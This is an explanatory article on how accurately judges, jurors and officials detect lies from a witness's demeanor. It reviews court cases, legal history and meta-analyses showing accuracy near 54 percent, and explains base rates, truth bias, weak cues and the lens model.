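# Judging honesty from demeanor: how accurate judges, juries and officials are

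## What demeanor is and why courts use it

Demeanor is how a person looks, sounds and behaves while speaking, as distinct from what the person says. Judges, jurors, asylum officials and police officers often rely on it when they decide whom to believe. In decades of psychology experiments, people judging whether strangers are lying have been right about 54 percent of statements, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

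A motor-vehicle case before the Supreme Court of British Columbia shows why a judge might consider a witness's manner. The plaintiff said that one of the defendants had been driving, while another defendant and the province's public insurer said that the plaintiff had. The plaintiff was unlikely to be mistaken about whether he was driving, so someone was probably lying. Sometimes a document or physical trace settles such a question. When nothing does, a judge may rely on how the witnesses came across. In Garib v. Randhawa (2019), another judge of the same court gave one man's testimony little weight, partly because the judge had watched him "cough, fidget, scratch his neck and at times appear quite nervous." Denault (2020) singles out this decision for criticism in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*.

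### What counts as demeanor

Lord Bingham, an English judge whom Gravett (2018) quotes in *Spotting the liar in the witness box*, defined demeanor as whatever characterizes a witness's way of giving evidence but does not appear in the typed transcript. Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, divides it into face, body and voice. The longer entry in Black's Law Dictionary includes yawns, shrugs and "furtive or meaningful glances."

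Some lawyers define demeanor as behavior alone, while others include dress, grooming and the face a person was born with. In *Demeanor Credibility*, Timony (2000) uses the broader definition and illustrates it with a story about the American defense lawyer Clarence Darrow. A key prosecution witness had bleary eyes, matted hair and filthy clothes. Darrow's only cross-examination was to ask him to stand up and turn around so that the jury could "get a good look" at him. The man's appearance could suggest to the jurors what sort of person he was, but it could not show them whether he was lying that day.

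American courts have even let jurors consider the demeanor of defendants who do not testify. In Commonwealth v. Ruiz, a Massachusetts heroin case discussed in *Judging Demeanor* (Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr, 2025), neither defendant testified. The jurors asked whether they could consider the defendants' body language, and the judge told them that it was not evidence but that they could consider what they had observed. They convicted one defendant and acquitted the other. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr argue that jurors in such a case use demeanor as evidence of character, asking whether the defendant looks like a criminal. The jurors in Ruiz were not detecting lies, because the defendants had made no statements to them that could be true or false.

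Demeanor is only one of the things that a fact-finder (the judge, jury or official who decides what happened) can weigh. Timony, who wrote as chief administrative law judge of the US Federal Trade Commission, lists the others:

- whether the witness was in a position to observe the event and is able to describe it
- bias toward one side
- character, including criminal convictions
- earlier statements that conflict with the testimony
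- other evidence that contradicts or supports it, above all documents that someone wrote in the ordinary course of business
- the plausibility of the story

Someone who never saw the witness can assess most of this from the file. Judges also seem to value it more than demeanor. Timony reports that when the law professor Richard Uviller surveyed fifty-six federal judges, they rated inconsistency within a witness's account and contradiction by outside evidence clearly highest, and demeanor somewhat above the middle.

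Manner and content are sometimes hard to separate. In a British immigration appeal, a judge wrote that the appellant evaded a question, struggled to answer and "looked particularly awkward." The two sides disagreed about whether the judge had relied on demeanor, and the Upper Tribunal read the dictionary meaning of "demeanor" as wide enough to include evasiveness. But unlike an awkward look, an evasive answer can usually be seen in a transcript. David Davidson, a former chief administrative law judge at the US National Labor Relations Board, made a similar point in a lecture that Timony quotes. Davidson said it does make an impression on him when a confident witness loses his poise because a lawyer produces a forgotten document, but the change usually comes with evasions and rationalizations that anyone can read in the record.

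Nobody disputes that a transcript loses the speaker's tone of voice, which can change what the words mean. Timony opens with a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a young man accused of murder by a sheriff repeats "I shot the store clerk" in disbelief. On paper, the line looks like a confession. A listener can tell from his tone what he means, but that is different from telling whether he is sincere.

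### Lies, errors and the two meanings of credibility

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead, while an error is a false statement the speaker believes is true. A passenger who wrongly swears that the traffic light was green may be lying or may have looked up a second too late, but the court receives the same false statement in either case.

Credibility concerns whether the fact-finder should believe a witness, and in many judgments the word just means honesty. Reliability concerns whether an honest witness perceived and remembers the events correctly. Judges use these terms inconsistently. The Canadian judgment *Faryna v. Chorny*, as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, includes powers of observation and memory in credibility, but the judge in *Healey v. Mault* (2021) called a flaw in a witness's reporting "a matter of reliability, not credibility."

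Fact-finders use demeanor to judge both whether witnesses are sincere and whether they are accurate. Wellborn observes that courts and lawyers have mostly connected demeanor with sincerity and said little about whether it reveals a witness's capacity to know the truth. Jurors, however, tend to assume that a confident witness is an accurate one, writes Mark Bennett, a US federal trial judge, in *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* (2017). They are then treating confidence, which is part of demeanor, as a sign of good memory. Even a judge who could detect every lie from demeanor would still believe witnesses who were honest but mistaken.

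### The traditional argument

In 1950, the American judge Jerome Frank gave the everyday version of the argument for judging honesty from demeanor. In a passage that Wellborn quotes, he wrote that everyone knows a man's intonations, fidgeting, use of his eyes and air of candor "may furnish valuable clues to his reliability," by which he seems to have meant his honesty. The full argument has four steps, and researchers test each of them differently.

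1. Lying changes the liar's state of mind. A liar fears exposure, or feels guilty, or has to work harder than an honest witness to keep a story straight. Researchers test this by comparing the stress and mental effort of people who lie with those of people who tell the truth.
2. The emotion or effort shows in the face, body or voice. The test is to record true and false statements and measure behaviors such as looking away or fidgeting. Psychologists call an observable feature that may differ between lies and truths a cue.
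3. An observer can read these signs. In accuracy experiments, people watch statements whose truth the experimenter knows and say which ones are lies. Surveys of what people believe liars do also bear on this step.
4. The person who saw and heard the witness is therefore the best judge. To test this, researchers compare people who watch a witness with people who have only the transcript.

A cue helps observers detect lies only if it occurs more often with lies than with truths. Even if lying makes people nervous, a nervous witness may be honest, because testifying makes honest people nervous too. South African appeal judges warned in S v Kelly (1980), which Gravett quotes, that an honest witness may be shy and hesitant, that a crafty one may feign honesty, and that demeanor is "at best, a tricky horse to ride." Questioning by someone who plainly disbelieves the witness also causes stress,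 which observers then mistake for deceit. Wellborn describes this mistake, which psychologists call the Othello error after the husband in Shakespeare's play who takes his wife's distress at a false accusation for proof of guilt.

It also matters where the argument fails, because that determines whether training could help. Training could fix the problem if liars gave off clear signs and jurors merely watched for the wrong ones, but not if there are hardly any signs to see.

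In 1924, the psychologist William Marston compared live with written testimony in an experiment that Wellborn summarizes. Two juries heard twelve witnesses in an experimental case, and two others read the transcript. The juries that heard the witnesses reached less accurate and less complete findings, largely because both believed a dishonest witness who told absurd details very confidently. Four juries and one case are weak evidence, but the experiment tested the lawyers' claim directly, which many later experiments do not.

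Lawyers still argue that seeing a witness helps a judge assess the evidence. The standard British authority is Clarke v Edinburgh and District Tramways (1919). Counsel's *Face value* recounts that Lord Shaw spoke in that case of the advantage of seeing a witness's manner, hesitation and "even the turns of the eyelid." Appeal courts still give that advantage as a reason for not overturning a trial judge's findings. Leggatt (2022), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, began his October lecture *Would you believe it?* with a poll of the audience. Of about 200 people, 85 percent said that a witness's demeanor may offer important information about honesty.

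### How the jury became the judge of credibility

Watching witnesses for signs of dishonesty is much older than the jury. Timony traces it to Roman judges, who heard testimony in person, and to fourteenth-century jurists who noted for the record that a witness had stammered, hesitated or shown fear. English courts used trial by ordeal in criminal cases until 1215, when the Church forbade priests to officiate. Historians place the first English criminal jury trial in 1220, at Westminster.

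For centuries, jurors seldom had to choose between conflicting sworn witnesses. *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* (Fisher 1997) traces how this changed in criminal trials. Until the middle of the sixteenth century, only the prosecution could call witnesses, and the accused could speak but not under oath. Accused felons could call their own sworn witnesses only from about 1700, and nowhere in the common-law world could they testify under oath themselves until the second half of the nineteenth century. Before these changes, a jury that heard two conflicting accounts could simply prefer the sworn one.

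Fisher attributes the delay to the authority of the oath. People were supposed to fear God too much to lie under oath, so if two sworn witnesses had flatly contradicted each other, the public would have seen that the oath did not work. As the oath lost its force, the legal system needed another source of public confidence and found it in the jury. In Fisher's account, the jury's main merit was that its mistakes stayed hidden, because jurors deliberate in secret and settle every conflict in the testimony without giving reasons.

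That is an interpretation of motives over several centuries, which is harder to prove than the dates. But one part of Fisher's history matters whether or not the rest is right. He finds that the largest changes came from events outside the courts, not from any conviction that jurors could or should settle such conflicts, or any evidence that they were good at it.

Not every court insisted on seeing the witness. Timony writes that English common-law courts and the rival courts of equity fought over the question, and that American federal courts heard almost no live testimony in equity cases for many years. It became regular there only with new rules in 1912. The federal rules of civil procedure now generally require testimony in open court. The committee that drafts those rules gives demeanor as one reason. Another, which doesn't depend on jurors being able to read demeanor, is that the ceremony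 of a trial and the presence of the fact-finder may push a witness to tell the truth.

By the late nineteenth century, the US Supreme Court was explaining the defendant's right to face prosecution witnesses partly by saying that it lets jurors observe a witness's demeanor and judge whether he is worthy of belief. In 1973 a federal appeals court said that "the jury is the lie detector," as quoted in HuffPost.

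### The same reasoning outside the courtroom

Many of the people who judge demeanor do so outside ordinary courts. The US immigration statute lists an applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness" as a basis for deciding credibility, Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr note. Administrative judges and hearing officers also weigh demeanor in disputes over disability, welfare and unemployment benefits. Some agencies hold these hearings by telephone, which leaves only the voice to judge. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted the practice in 1982, Timony reports, reasoning that a hearing officer could judge credibility from pauses, responses and signs of irritation.

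Police officers apply the same reasoning earlier, while they are still deciding whom to suspect. Denault quotes an interrogation manual that treats a change in a person's normal eye contact as a possible sign of deception if it comes at the right moment and along with other signs. He objects that so many conditions make the advice useless in practice and give its promoters an excuse whenever it fails. A juror who misreads a witness can still weigh that impression against the other evidence in the case, but a detective's impression may determine which evidence anyone looks for.

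### Accuracy, truth bias and base rate

Most experiments on these judgments follow a simple design, which Gravett describes. Researchers record volunteers, typically students, telling true or false stories. Other volunteers watch the recordings, decide whether each speaker was lying and say how confident they are. Accuracy is the share of all statements, true and false, that an observer classifies correctly.

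Interpreting an accuracy figure requires two more terms. Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements true than false, regardless of whether they are true. The base rate is the share of statements in a given setting that are lies. If an observer believes everyone and 50 of 100 statements are lies, the observer's accuracy is 50 percent. If only 10 are lies, it is 90 percent, even though the observer has caught no liars. Experimenters can set the base rate in advance, but nobody knows what it is among witnesses at trial.

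## Measuring how often people spot a lie

In a typical experiment of this kind, about forty observers each judge one statement from each of sixteen strangers. Each statement lasts a little under a minute. These are medians from the 206 published and unpublished reports that the psychologists Bond and DePaulo reviewed in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Their review is also the main source of the 54 percent figure.

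### What the experimenters do

Jaume Masip and colleagues ran an unusually large experiment of this kind with fifty participants. Each participant answered eight short questions about such things as a favorite vacation spot, a least favorite class or a parent's job, lying in four randomly chosen answers and telling the truth in the other four. Every participant then judged the answers of the other forty-nine. Participants flagged any answer they already knew to be true or false because the speaker was a friend, and the researchers discarded those judgments. Of the remaining 19,348 judgments, 55 percent were right. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2021) describes the experiment and reuses its data.

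Some experimenters pay people to try harder. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students at the University of California San Diego each recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and could earn a reward for being convincing. Online viewers earned money for guessing correctly which accounts were true, but did little better than chance.

In an experiment, researchers know which statements are false because they told people to lie. They have no such record for court testimony, and they can't check jurors' judgments against the verdict, since jurors who believed the wrong witness may have reached the wrong verdict. The drawback of experiments is that everyone has to lie, including people who would hate to do so in ordinary life.

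Studies usually show observers as many lies as truths, so an observer who guesses, believes everyone or suspects everyone will score 50 percent on average. A higher average means that observers can tell some lies from truths. In Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 of the 384 groups of observers judged equal numbers of lies and truths.

Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which observers knew the speaker, had training, used a polygraph or could replay the recording and count behaviors. Their average therefore describes people who judge a stranger once, in real time, from what the stranger says and does.

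### What the observers got right

The review covers 24,483 observers and research from 1941 to 2005. On average, observers recognized 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies, which gives the overall accuracy of 54 percent. Random guessing would have caught slightly more of the lies, but it would also have mistaken half of the truths for lies, compared with 39 percent for the observers.

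Average accuracy varies little between experiments. The best group of observers scored 73 percent and the worst 31 percent, but results this far from the average come from experiments with few judgments. Observers in the largest experiment got 54.3 percent of their 10,304 judgments right. Bond and DePaulo found that observers did about as badly in unpublished studies as in published ones, which suggests that the low average isn't due to journals preferring discouraging results.

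In the review, people who watched video without sound were also right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for those who had only sound and 54.0 percent for those who had both. These figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. When researchers made the comparison within the same experiment, observers who had both sound and picture did no better, or only very slightly better, than those who had sound alone. Observers who saw only a speaker's face, or only the body, could not tell lies from truths.

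A few researchers also gave some observers a written transcript. In ten comparisons, readers did better than people who watched silent video. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between readers and people who heard the speakers, with or without a picture, though with so few comparisons they could have missed a small advantage for either side. Still, the traditional argument for live testimony implies that people who see and hear a witness should clearly outperform readers, and they did not. Readers also believed fewer statements than people who both saw and heard the speaker.

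### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

When an observer concludes that a witness is lying, the weight that judgment deserves depends on how often observers say "lie" about lies and how often they say it about truths. In the review, observers judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths to be lies. Dividing 0.47 by 0.39 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Multiplying the prior odds that a witness is lying by the likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives the odds after a "lie" verdict. If lying and honesty seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55 percent. This is close to Bond and DePaulo's direct count, in which 56 percent of "lie" verdicts were correct in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. If the prior probability of lying was only 10 percent, the odds of 1 to 9 become 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12 percent. Raising a 10 percent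 probability to even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 9.

A verdict of "truth" is about as weak. It lowers a 10 percent suspicion to roughly 9 percent.

The next table applies the same two rates, 47 and 61 percent, to settings where lies are rarer or more common.

| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy of the typical observer | Accuracy of someone who believes everyone | Chance that a "lie" verdict is right |
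|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 51% | 25% | 78% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, the typical observer catches 47 of the liars and wrongly accuses 351 honest people. Those false accusations are why the observer is much less accurate than someone who believes everyone.

The investigator in the last row questions mostly liars, so he is right about nine times in ten when he decides that someone is lying. He may well conclude that he is unusually good at spotting lies, although he is no better at it than anyone else and his overall accuracy is below 50 percent.

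Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, published this way of calculating accuracy in 2001. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* summarizes the formula, which multiplies accuracy on truths by the share of truths, multiplies accuracy on lies by the share of lies, and adds the two results. In 2006, Levine and colleagues tested the formula by varying the share of lies and reported that accuracy changed in a straight line, as predicted.

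The table assumes that observers are equally trusting everywhere, but people probably become warier where they expect more lies, and liars probably look for trusting listeners. Greater suspicion would change the kinds of errors more than their number. In the 2006 review, the groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes the same pattern in experiments where researchers made observers suspicious. The observers got better at spotting lies and worse at recognizing truths, and the two changes canceled out. Officials who pride themselves on being hard to fool may therefore be disbelieving more honest people.

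Levine calls the gap between accuracy on truths (61 percent) and on lies (47 percent) the veracity effect. Because of that gap, 54 percent is the expected accuracy only when half of the statements are lies, so anyone applying the research to a court or an asylum office should start from the separate figures for truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the data from the 2006 review, focusing on this gap, truth bias and the even split of truths and lies that researchers nearly always use. The reanalysis can correct the habit of quoting 54 percent as if it applied everywhere, but because it uses old experiments, it can't show whether people have become better at spotting lies.

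### Why the speaker matters more than the observer

In a second review, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo looked for people who were much better than others at spotting lies, whom courts could try to pick as judges. They found that observers hardly differ in ability, while speakers differ greatly in how honest they look. Levine, Daiku and Masip quote the review's estimate that speakers vary about seven times as much as observers do.

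Masip's fifty participants, who each served as both speaker and observer, show the pattern on a smaller scale. The observers' accuracy scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 3 percentage points. Each observer made nearly 400 judgments, and with that many, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points even if everyone had the same ability. Speakers' scores, based on how often others judged them correctly, had a standard deviation of 8 points, which is too large for luck to explain.

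The observers did differ in how trusting they were. The share of answers that an observer believed had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, three times that for accuracy. The choice of observer therefore noticeably affects a speaker's chance of being believed but has very little effect on the chance of being judged correctly. These were students answering harmless questions, so the exact numbers may not apply to courts. But if judges vary in the same way, getting a skeptical judge puts a witness at a disadvantage whether or not the witness is honest.

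In Levine's account, observers respond to a speaker's overall manner. He traces the impression of honesty to eleven behaviors and impressions that people take in together, and reports that it has little to do with whether the speaker is telling the truth. Almost everyone correctly judges the speakers he calls "matched," who look as honest as they are, but misjudges "mismatched" speakers, who include smooth liars and honest people who are socially awkward. By choosing mismatched speakers, Levine has designed experiments in which observers reliably do worse than chance. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (2019) describes this work and mentions speakers with social anxiety or autism as examples of honest people who may make a poor impression.

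Jurors cannot be relied on to correct each other's mistakes, because they all watch the same witness. If he is honest but awkward, most of them are likely to misjudge him in the same way, so their agreement is mainly evidence of the impression he gives. If twelve jurors made their errors independently, a unanimous impression that he was lying would be useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 9 (1.2 to the twelfth power).

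An experimenter who recruits hundreds of observers but records only a few speakers may have measured little more than the quirks of those speakers. Levine, Daiku and Masip suggest that this is one reason surprising results in deception research often fail to replicate.

### Believing by default

Levine proposed truth-default theory to explain both the truth bias and the low accuracy. According to the theory, people ordinarily accept what others tell them and consider whether it is true only when something prompts them to. Levine thinks this default serves people well, because most communication is honest and a small number of prolific liars tell most of the lies. The drawback is that a lie usually succeeds if nothing arouses suspicion.

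His favorite example comes from psychology experiments in which an assistant poses as another volunteer. The real volunteers almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, likewise notes that people in typical deception experiments seldom judge whether a speaker is honest unless the researcher asks. Being asked stops them from simply assuming honesty, which the theory describes as the default. Laboratory observers believe about 56 percent of statements, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are more trusting in daily life.

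Jurors are closer to the laboratory observers, since a lawyer may spend an hour suggesting that the witness is a liar. Once something prompts people to judge honesty, the theory predicts that their quick impressions will depend on demeanor. If they think more carefully, their accuracy depends on how much they can learn from what the witness says and how well they know the background.

Levine's explanation for why observers score 54 percent rather than 50 is that a few people are terrible liars. Everyone sees through them, while for most other people looking honest has nothing to do with being honest. We can use the figures from the 2006 review to work out how many terrible liars this would take. Suppose observers believe 61 percent of speakers whether or not they are lying, except for some liars whom everybody catches. If 13 percent of liars are that transparent, observers will catch them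 and 39 percent of the rest, or 47 percent of all liars, which matches what Bond and DePaulo found.

The match does not prove Levine right, because one can always choose the share of transparent liars to fit the average. A faint sign of deceit in every liar would produce the same average. The two explanations make different predictions about individual speakers. Some speakers are much easier to judge than others, which somewhat favors Levine but doesn't show that the easy ones are a small, separate group.

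Bond and DePaulo propose another explanation for the truth bias, which is that people apply a double standard to lying. They see their own lies as small and practical but picture other liars as anxious and ashamed. Most liars don't look like that, so observers believe them. Observers are also reluctant to label a stranger a liar. Four experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* did not support a different idea, suggested by some psychologists, that people believe as a mental shortcut and become more critical when they have time to think. The bias declined regardless of how much time people had, and the last experiment suggested that the decline depended on whether the statement seemed consistent with itself. If so, some of the apparent blind trust is a reaction to the content, and a well-constructed lie would benefit from it as much as the truth.

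### What "barely above chance" means

Bond and DePaulo also measured people's ability to detect lies with a statistic called *d*, the difference between how honest the truths seemed and how honest the lies seemed, divided by the spread among observers. The result was about 0.40, which they call "nontrivial." It is larger than the typical effect in some 60 percent of the 474 areas of social psychology they used for comparison. Levine, Daiku and Masip go further and say that rounding 54 percent down to chance is factually wrong.

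Observers' advantage over chance is real. With this many judgments, luck is not a plausible explanation. But *d* is 0.40 largely because observers differ little from one another, and dividing by a small spread makes a small advantage look bigger. The figure shows that the advantage is consistent, but a witness whose freedom depends on being believed has more reason to care how large the advantage is.

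For that purpose, another statistic in the same review, *d′* ("d-prime"), is more informative. It measures the distance, in standard deviations, between the centers of two bell curves, one for how honest truthful statements appear and one for how honest lies appear. The average *d′* in the review was 0.24, so the centers are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart and the curves overlap by about 90 percent. Even an observer who used the best possible cutoff between them would correctly classify only 55 percent of an even mix of truths and lies. The two statistics are therefore consistent. People are reliably better than chance, but by too little to settle whether a particular witness is lying.

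Levine limits the low average to people who must decide in real time by watching the speaker, who have no evidence or knowledge of motives, and who face equal numbers of truths and lies. It therefore doesn't show how often people discover lies outside the laboratory, where they mostly do so later, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts the lie. A court that has documents and other witnesses can do better than 54 percent. The experiments measure how accurately people judge honesty from demeanor and a brief statement alone. A judge is most tempted to rely on these when there is no other evidence.

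Defenders of live testimony can fairly object that a trial is different from a one-minute video. A trial judge may watch a witness for hours, which should help, since observers in experiments scored 56 percent if they had seen the speaker beforehand and 52 percent if they had not. However, witnesses usually have months to plan what they will say, which should make judging them harder, since observers did slightly worse when speakers had time to plan. In the eleven studies that tested the effect of questioning the speaker in person, people who talked with the speaker were not significantly more accurate than people who looked on, but they were more inclined to believe the speaker.

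## Which behaviors go with lying, and which people believe do

Observers may misjudge honesty because they look for the wrong signs or because liars show few signs. To find out which, researchers have compared what liars do with what people say liars do and with what makes observers suspicious in practice.

### What liars do differently

The largest review of this kind, *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), combined 120 studies of 158 cues. Most of the cues had no reliable connection with lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) later converted the data to correlations. A correlation of 0 means that people show a behavior equally when lying and when telling the truth, 1 would mean that the behavior is a perfect sign of lying, and a negative number means that liars show it less.

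The correlation between eye contact and lying was .00, based on 32 samples with nearly 1,500 people. Some researchers measured gaze aversion separately, and its correlation with lying was .05. For fidgeting, the correlation was .00 when people fidgeted with their own bodies and .04 in studies that did not distinguish types of fidgeting. So when the judge in Garib v. Randhawa held a man's fidgeting and neck-scratching against him, he was relying on behavior that is about as common among honest people as among liars.

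Liars did seem slightly more nervous (.12) and spoke at a slightly higher pitch (.14). The stronger cues were mostly broad impressions or features of the story. Liars came across as less cooperative (−.32) and less direct (−.30). They also gave fewer details (−.20), and their stories were less logically structured (−.16) and less plausible (−.11).

Even these differences don't help much in judging a single witness. With an even mix of truths and lies, an observer who judges by nervousness alone would be right at most 55 percent of the time, according to the bell-curve calculation used earlier for *d′*. The maximum is 58 percent for the amount of detail and 63 percent for cooperativeness.

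### What people say liars do

In 2006, the Global Deception Research Team published a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries. According to Hartwig and Bond, people in 51 of them mentioned gaze most often as a sign of lying. People also commonly expect liars to fidget, shift their posture, stumble over words and speak in a higher voice, but of these, only the higher voice has much evidence to support it.

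Police officers share these beliefs. In *Strong, but Wrong* (2016), Bogaard and colleagues questioned officers and students, and both groups thought that liars look away and move around more. The groups' beliefs about what liars say were closer to the research findings.

People probably still believe that liars look away partly because they learn it as children, from parents who say "look at me and tell me the truth," and partly because it fits the picture of the anxious, ashamed liar that Bond and DePaulo describe. People expect someone who is ashamed to look away.

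Experience seldom corrects the belief, because people often never learn whether someone lied to them. A customs officer who waves a smuggler through will usually not hear about it. The cases people remember are also likely to support the belief. An officer may remember a suspect who looked at the floor and later confessed, but is unlikely to find out that a suspect who held his gaze was lying. Some professional training repeats the belief, as in the interrogation manual that Denault criticizes.

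### What makes observers suspicious

People are poor at describing how they judge honesty. To find out what observers respond to, Hartwig and Bond collected studies in which nearly 19,000 observers judged 153 groups of speakers. They calculated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with seeming deceptive. The table compares some of these correlations with the same cues' correlations with actual lying.

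| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with seeming deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Gaze aversion | .05 | .28 |
| Fidgeting with an object | −.02 | .49 |
| Seeming nervous | .12 | .30 |
| Higher pitch | .14 | .07 |
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Plausibility of the story | −.11 | −.47 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | .19 | .49 |
| Sounding direct | −.30 | −.44 |
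| Seeming cooperative | −.32 | −.41 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

Gaze aversion made speakers seem less honest, but thirty other cues were more strongly related to observers' judgments. People evidently repeat the stereotype when a researcher asks how they spot liars, but rely more on other cues when they judge a speaker. A judge who says in her written reasons that a witness would not meet her eye may sincerely believe that this is why she disbelieved him, even if his vague story or hesitant voice influenced her more.

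The stereotype can still hurt a witness who fits it closely. In twelve samples, speakers acted out the body language that people expect from liars, and this correlated .38 with seeming deceptive. Observers also tended to trust people with baby faces (a correlation of −.37 with seeming deceptive), a feature that a witness cannot control.

Hartwig and Bond compared 57 cues and found that those that went with lying also tended to make people seem deceptive. The correlation was .59, or .72 when they used only studies that had measured both in the same speakers. Observers' main mistake was to read too much into the cues, which were on average nearly three times as strongly related to seeming deceptive as to lying.

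The researchers conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. That is true of the list as a whole, but seeming incompetent is an exception. It did more than any other cue to make speakers look dishonest, yet it had almost no connection with lying in the three samples with data, which totaled 90 people. With so few people, a modest connection could have gone unnoticed. But if there is none, observers are penalizing witnesses who are merely inarticulate or out of their depth.

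Some of the closest agreement between what people believe about lying and what actually goes with it also concerns the story rather than the speaker's manner. Observers rightly distrust accounts that are thin, illogical or implausible, but they could notice these flaws in a transcript, so this is no reason to trust their reading of faces.

### Weak cues or wrong beliefs: the lens model

To measure how much each problem limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It applies whenever someone must judge a hidden fact from imperfect cues, as a physician does when estimating from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. The observer sees the fact only through the cues, as if through a lens. An inaccurate judgment may be due to the cues or to how the observer uses them.

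In its simplest form, the model is a multiplication:

accuracy = predictability of lying × consistency of judgment × match

Each term is a correlation, and researchers obtain them as follows.

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between observers' judgments and whether the speakers were in fact lying. Hartwig and Bond took a value of .21 from the 2006 review of accuracy. It corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4.
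- **Predictability of lying** shows how much the cues could reveal to someone who used them perfectly. Researchers record several cues for each speaker and find the weighted combination that best predicts who is lying. The correlation between these predictions and the truth averaged .36 across 59 samples.
- **Consistency of judgment** shows how closely observers' judgments follow the cues. Researchers again find the best weighted combination, but this time to predict whom the observers will think deceptive. The average correlation was .63 across 30 samples.
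- **Match** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if observers give the cues roughly the right relative weights.

Nobody had reported the match in the individual studies, so Hartwig and Bond worked it out from the other three numbers:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

A match of .93 is so close to perfect that raising it to 1 would increase accuracy only from .21 to .23. If observers applied their present weights with complete consistency, accuracy would reach .33. If the cues revealed lying perfectly and observers used them no better than they do now, it would reach .59. The weakness of the cues is therefore the main limit on accuracy. Across 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, the cues predicted the fact being judged with an average correlation of .80, compared with .36 for lying.

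The figure of .93 is less certain than it looks, because any error in the other three figures affects it. The multiplication also assumes that observers pick up nothing useful beyond the measured cues. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge this in a footnote, where they use estimates from research on other topics for what the measured cues might miss and calculate that the match could be as low as .73. Perfect weights would then raise accuracy to about .27, so wrong beliefs would reduce accuracy somewhat more than the main result suggests, though still less than the weakness of the cues does.

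This would also explain why teaching people the right cues has helped so little, since they already use most of them. It would be more useful to make liars and honest people behave differently from each other. One way is to withhold evidence during an interview, so that a liar may unknowingly contradict it.

### Combining many cues

Defenders of reading nonverbal behavior object that reviews such as *Cues to Deception* assess each behavior separately. A pause or a shrug may mean little alone and more in combination with other signs. They also argue that behavior reveals more when the liar has a lot to lose. Some of them sell training in reading behavior, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable and testable.

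Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, analyzed studies in which researchers had combined at least two cues to predict which statements were lies. The studies covered 144 groups of speakers and almost 27,000 statements. The combined cues had an average correlation of .52 with lying, compared with .43 for the best single cue in each study, so the other cues improved prediction modestly.

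A correlation of .52 overstates how well the formulas would work in practice. Researchers who already know which statements are lies can choose the weights that best fit those statements, including their accidental features, so the formulas will fit new speakers less well. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would then fall to .42, equivalent to an accuracy of about 68 percent. They used a standard correction and did not test the formulas on new statements.

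If such a formula made errors equally often in both directions, its verdict of "lie" would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary observer. That verdict would raise the probability that someone is lying from 10 percent to 19 percent, which is a real improvement but far from enough to decide a case.

A judge could not easily match even this. To build a formula, researchers need many statements from people in similar circumstances and need to know which were lies. They can then take their time scoring each behavior. A court hears a few witnesses, each in different circumstances, and usually has no record of the truth to learn from.

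The 68 percent figure also does not apply to demeanor alone. In the average study, nearly half of the cues concerned what people said, and only a fifth were visible. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of cues made no significant difference to how well lies could be detected, but they did not show that someone watching only the face and body could reach 68 percent.

The combined cues worked about as well for highly motivated speakers (.55), most of whom were covering up a crime, as for those with no special motivation (.54). Hartwig and Bond suggest that honest people under suspicion are as anxious as liars to be believed. With only 16 highly motivated groups, the result can't rule out a moderate effect of stakes, but it doesn't support the idea that lies become obvious when the stakes are high.

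### Whether the known cues are real

All of these calculations depend on the published correlations being roughly accurate. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argues that many of those correlations may be much too high, because studies are small, only a few researchers have examined some of the cues, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

Luke used Monte Carlo simulations to show how these problems work together. In these simulations, a computer generates the results of thousands of imaginary studies. The researcher first sets how strongly a cue is connected with lying, then adds the random variation found in real samples and keeps only the results that a journal would be likely to publish. The researcher can then compare these results with the true strength of the connection to see how much the published literature would exaggerate the cue.

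Suppose many studies each compare 20 liars with 20 honest people on a cue for which the true difference is a tenth of a standard deviation. With samples this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and only about one study in twenty would find one that large. If journals published only those studies, every published estimate would overstate the size of the difference at least sixfold, and about one in five would point in the wrong direction.

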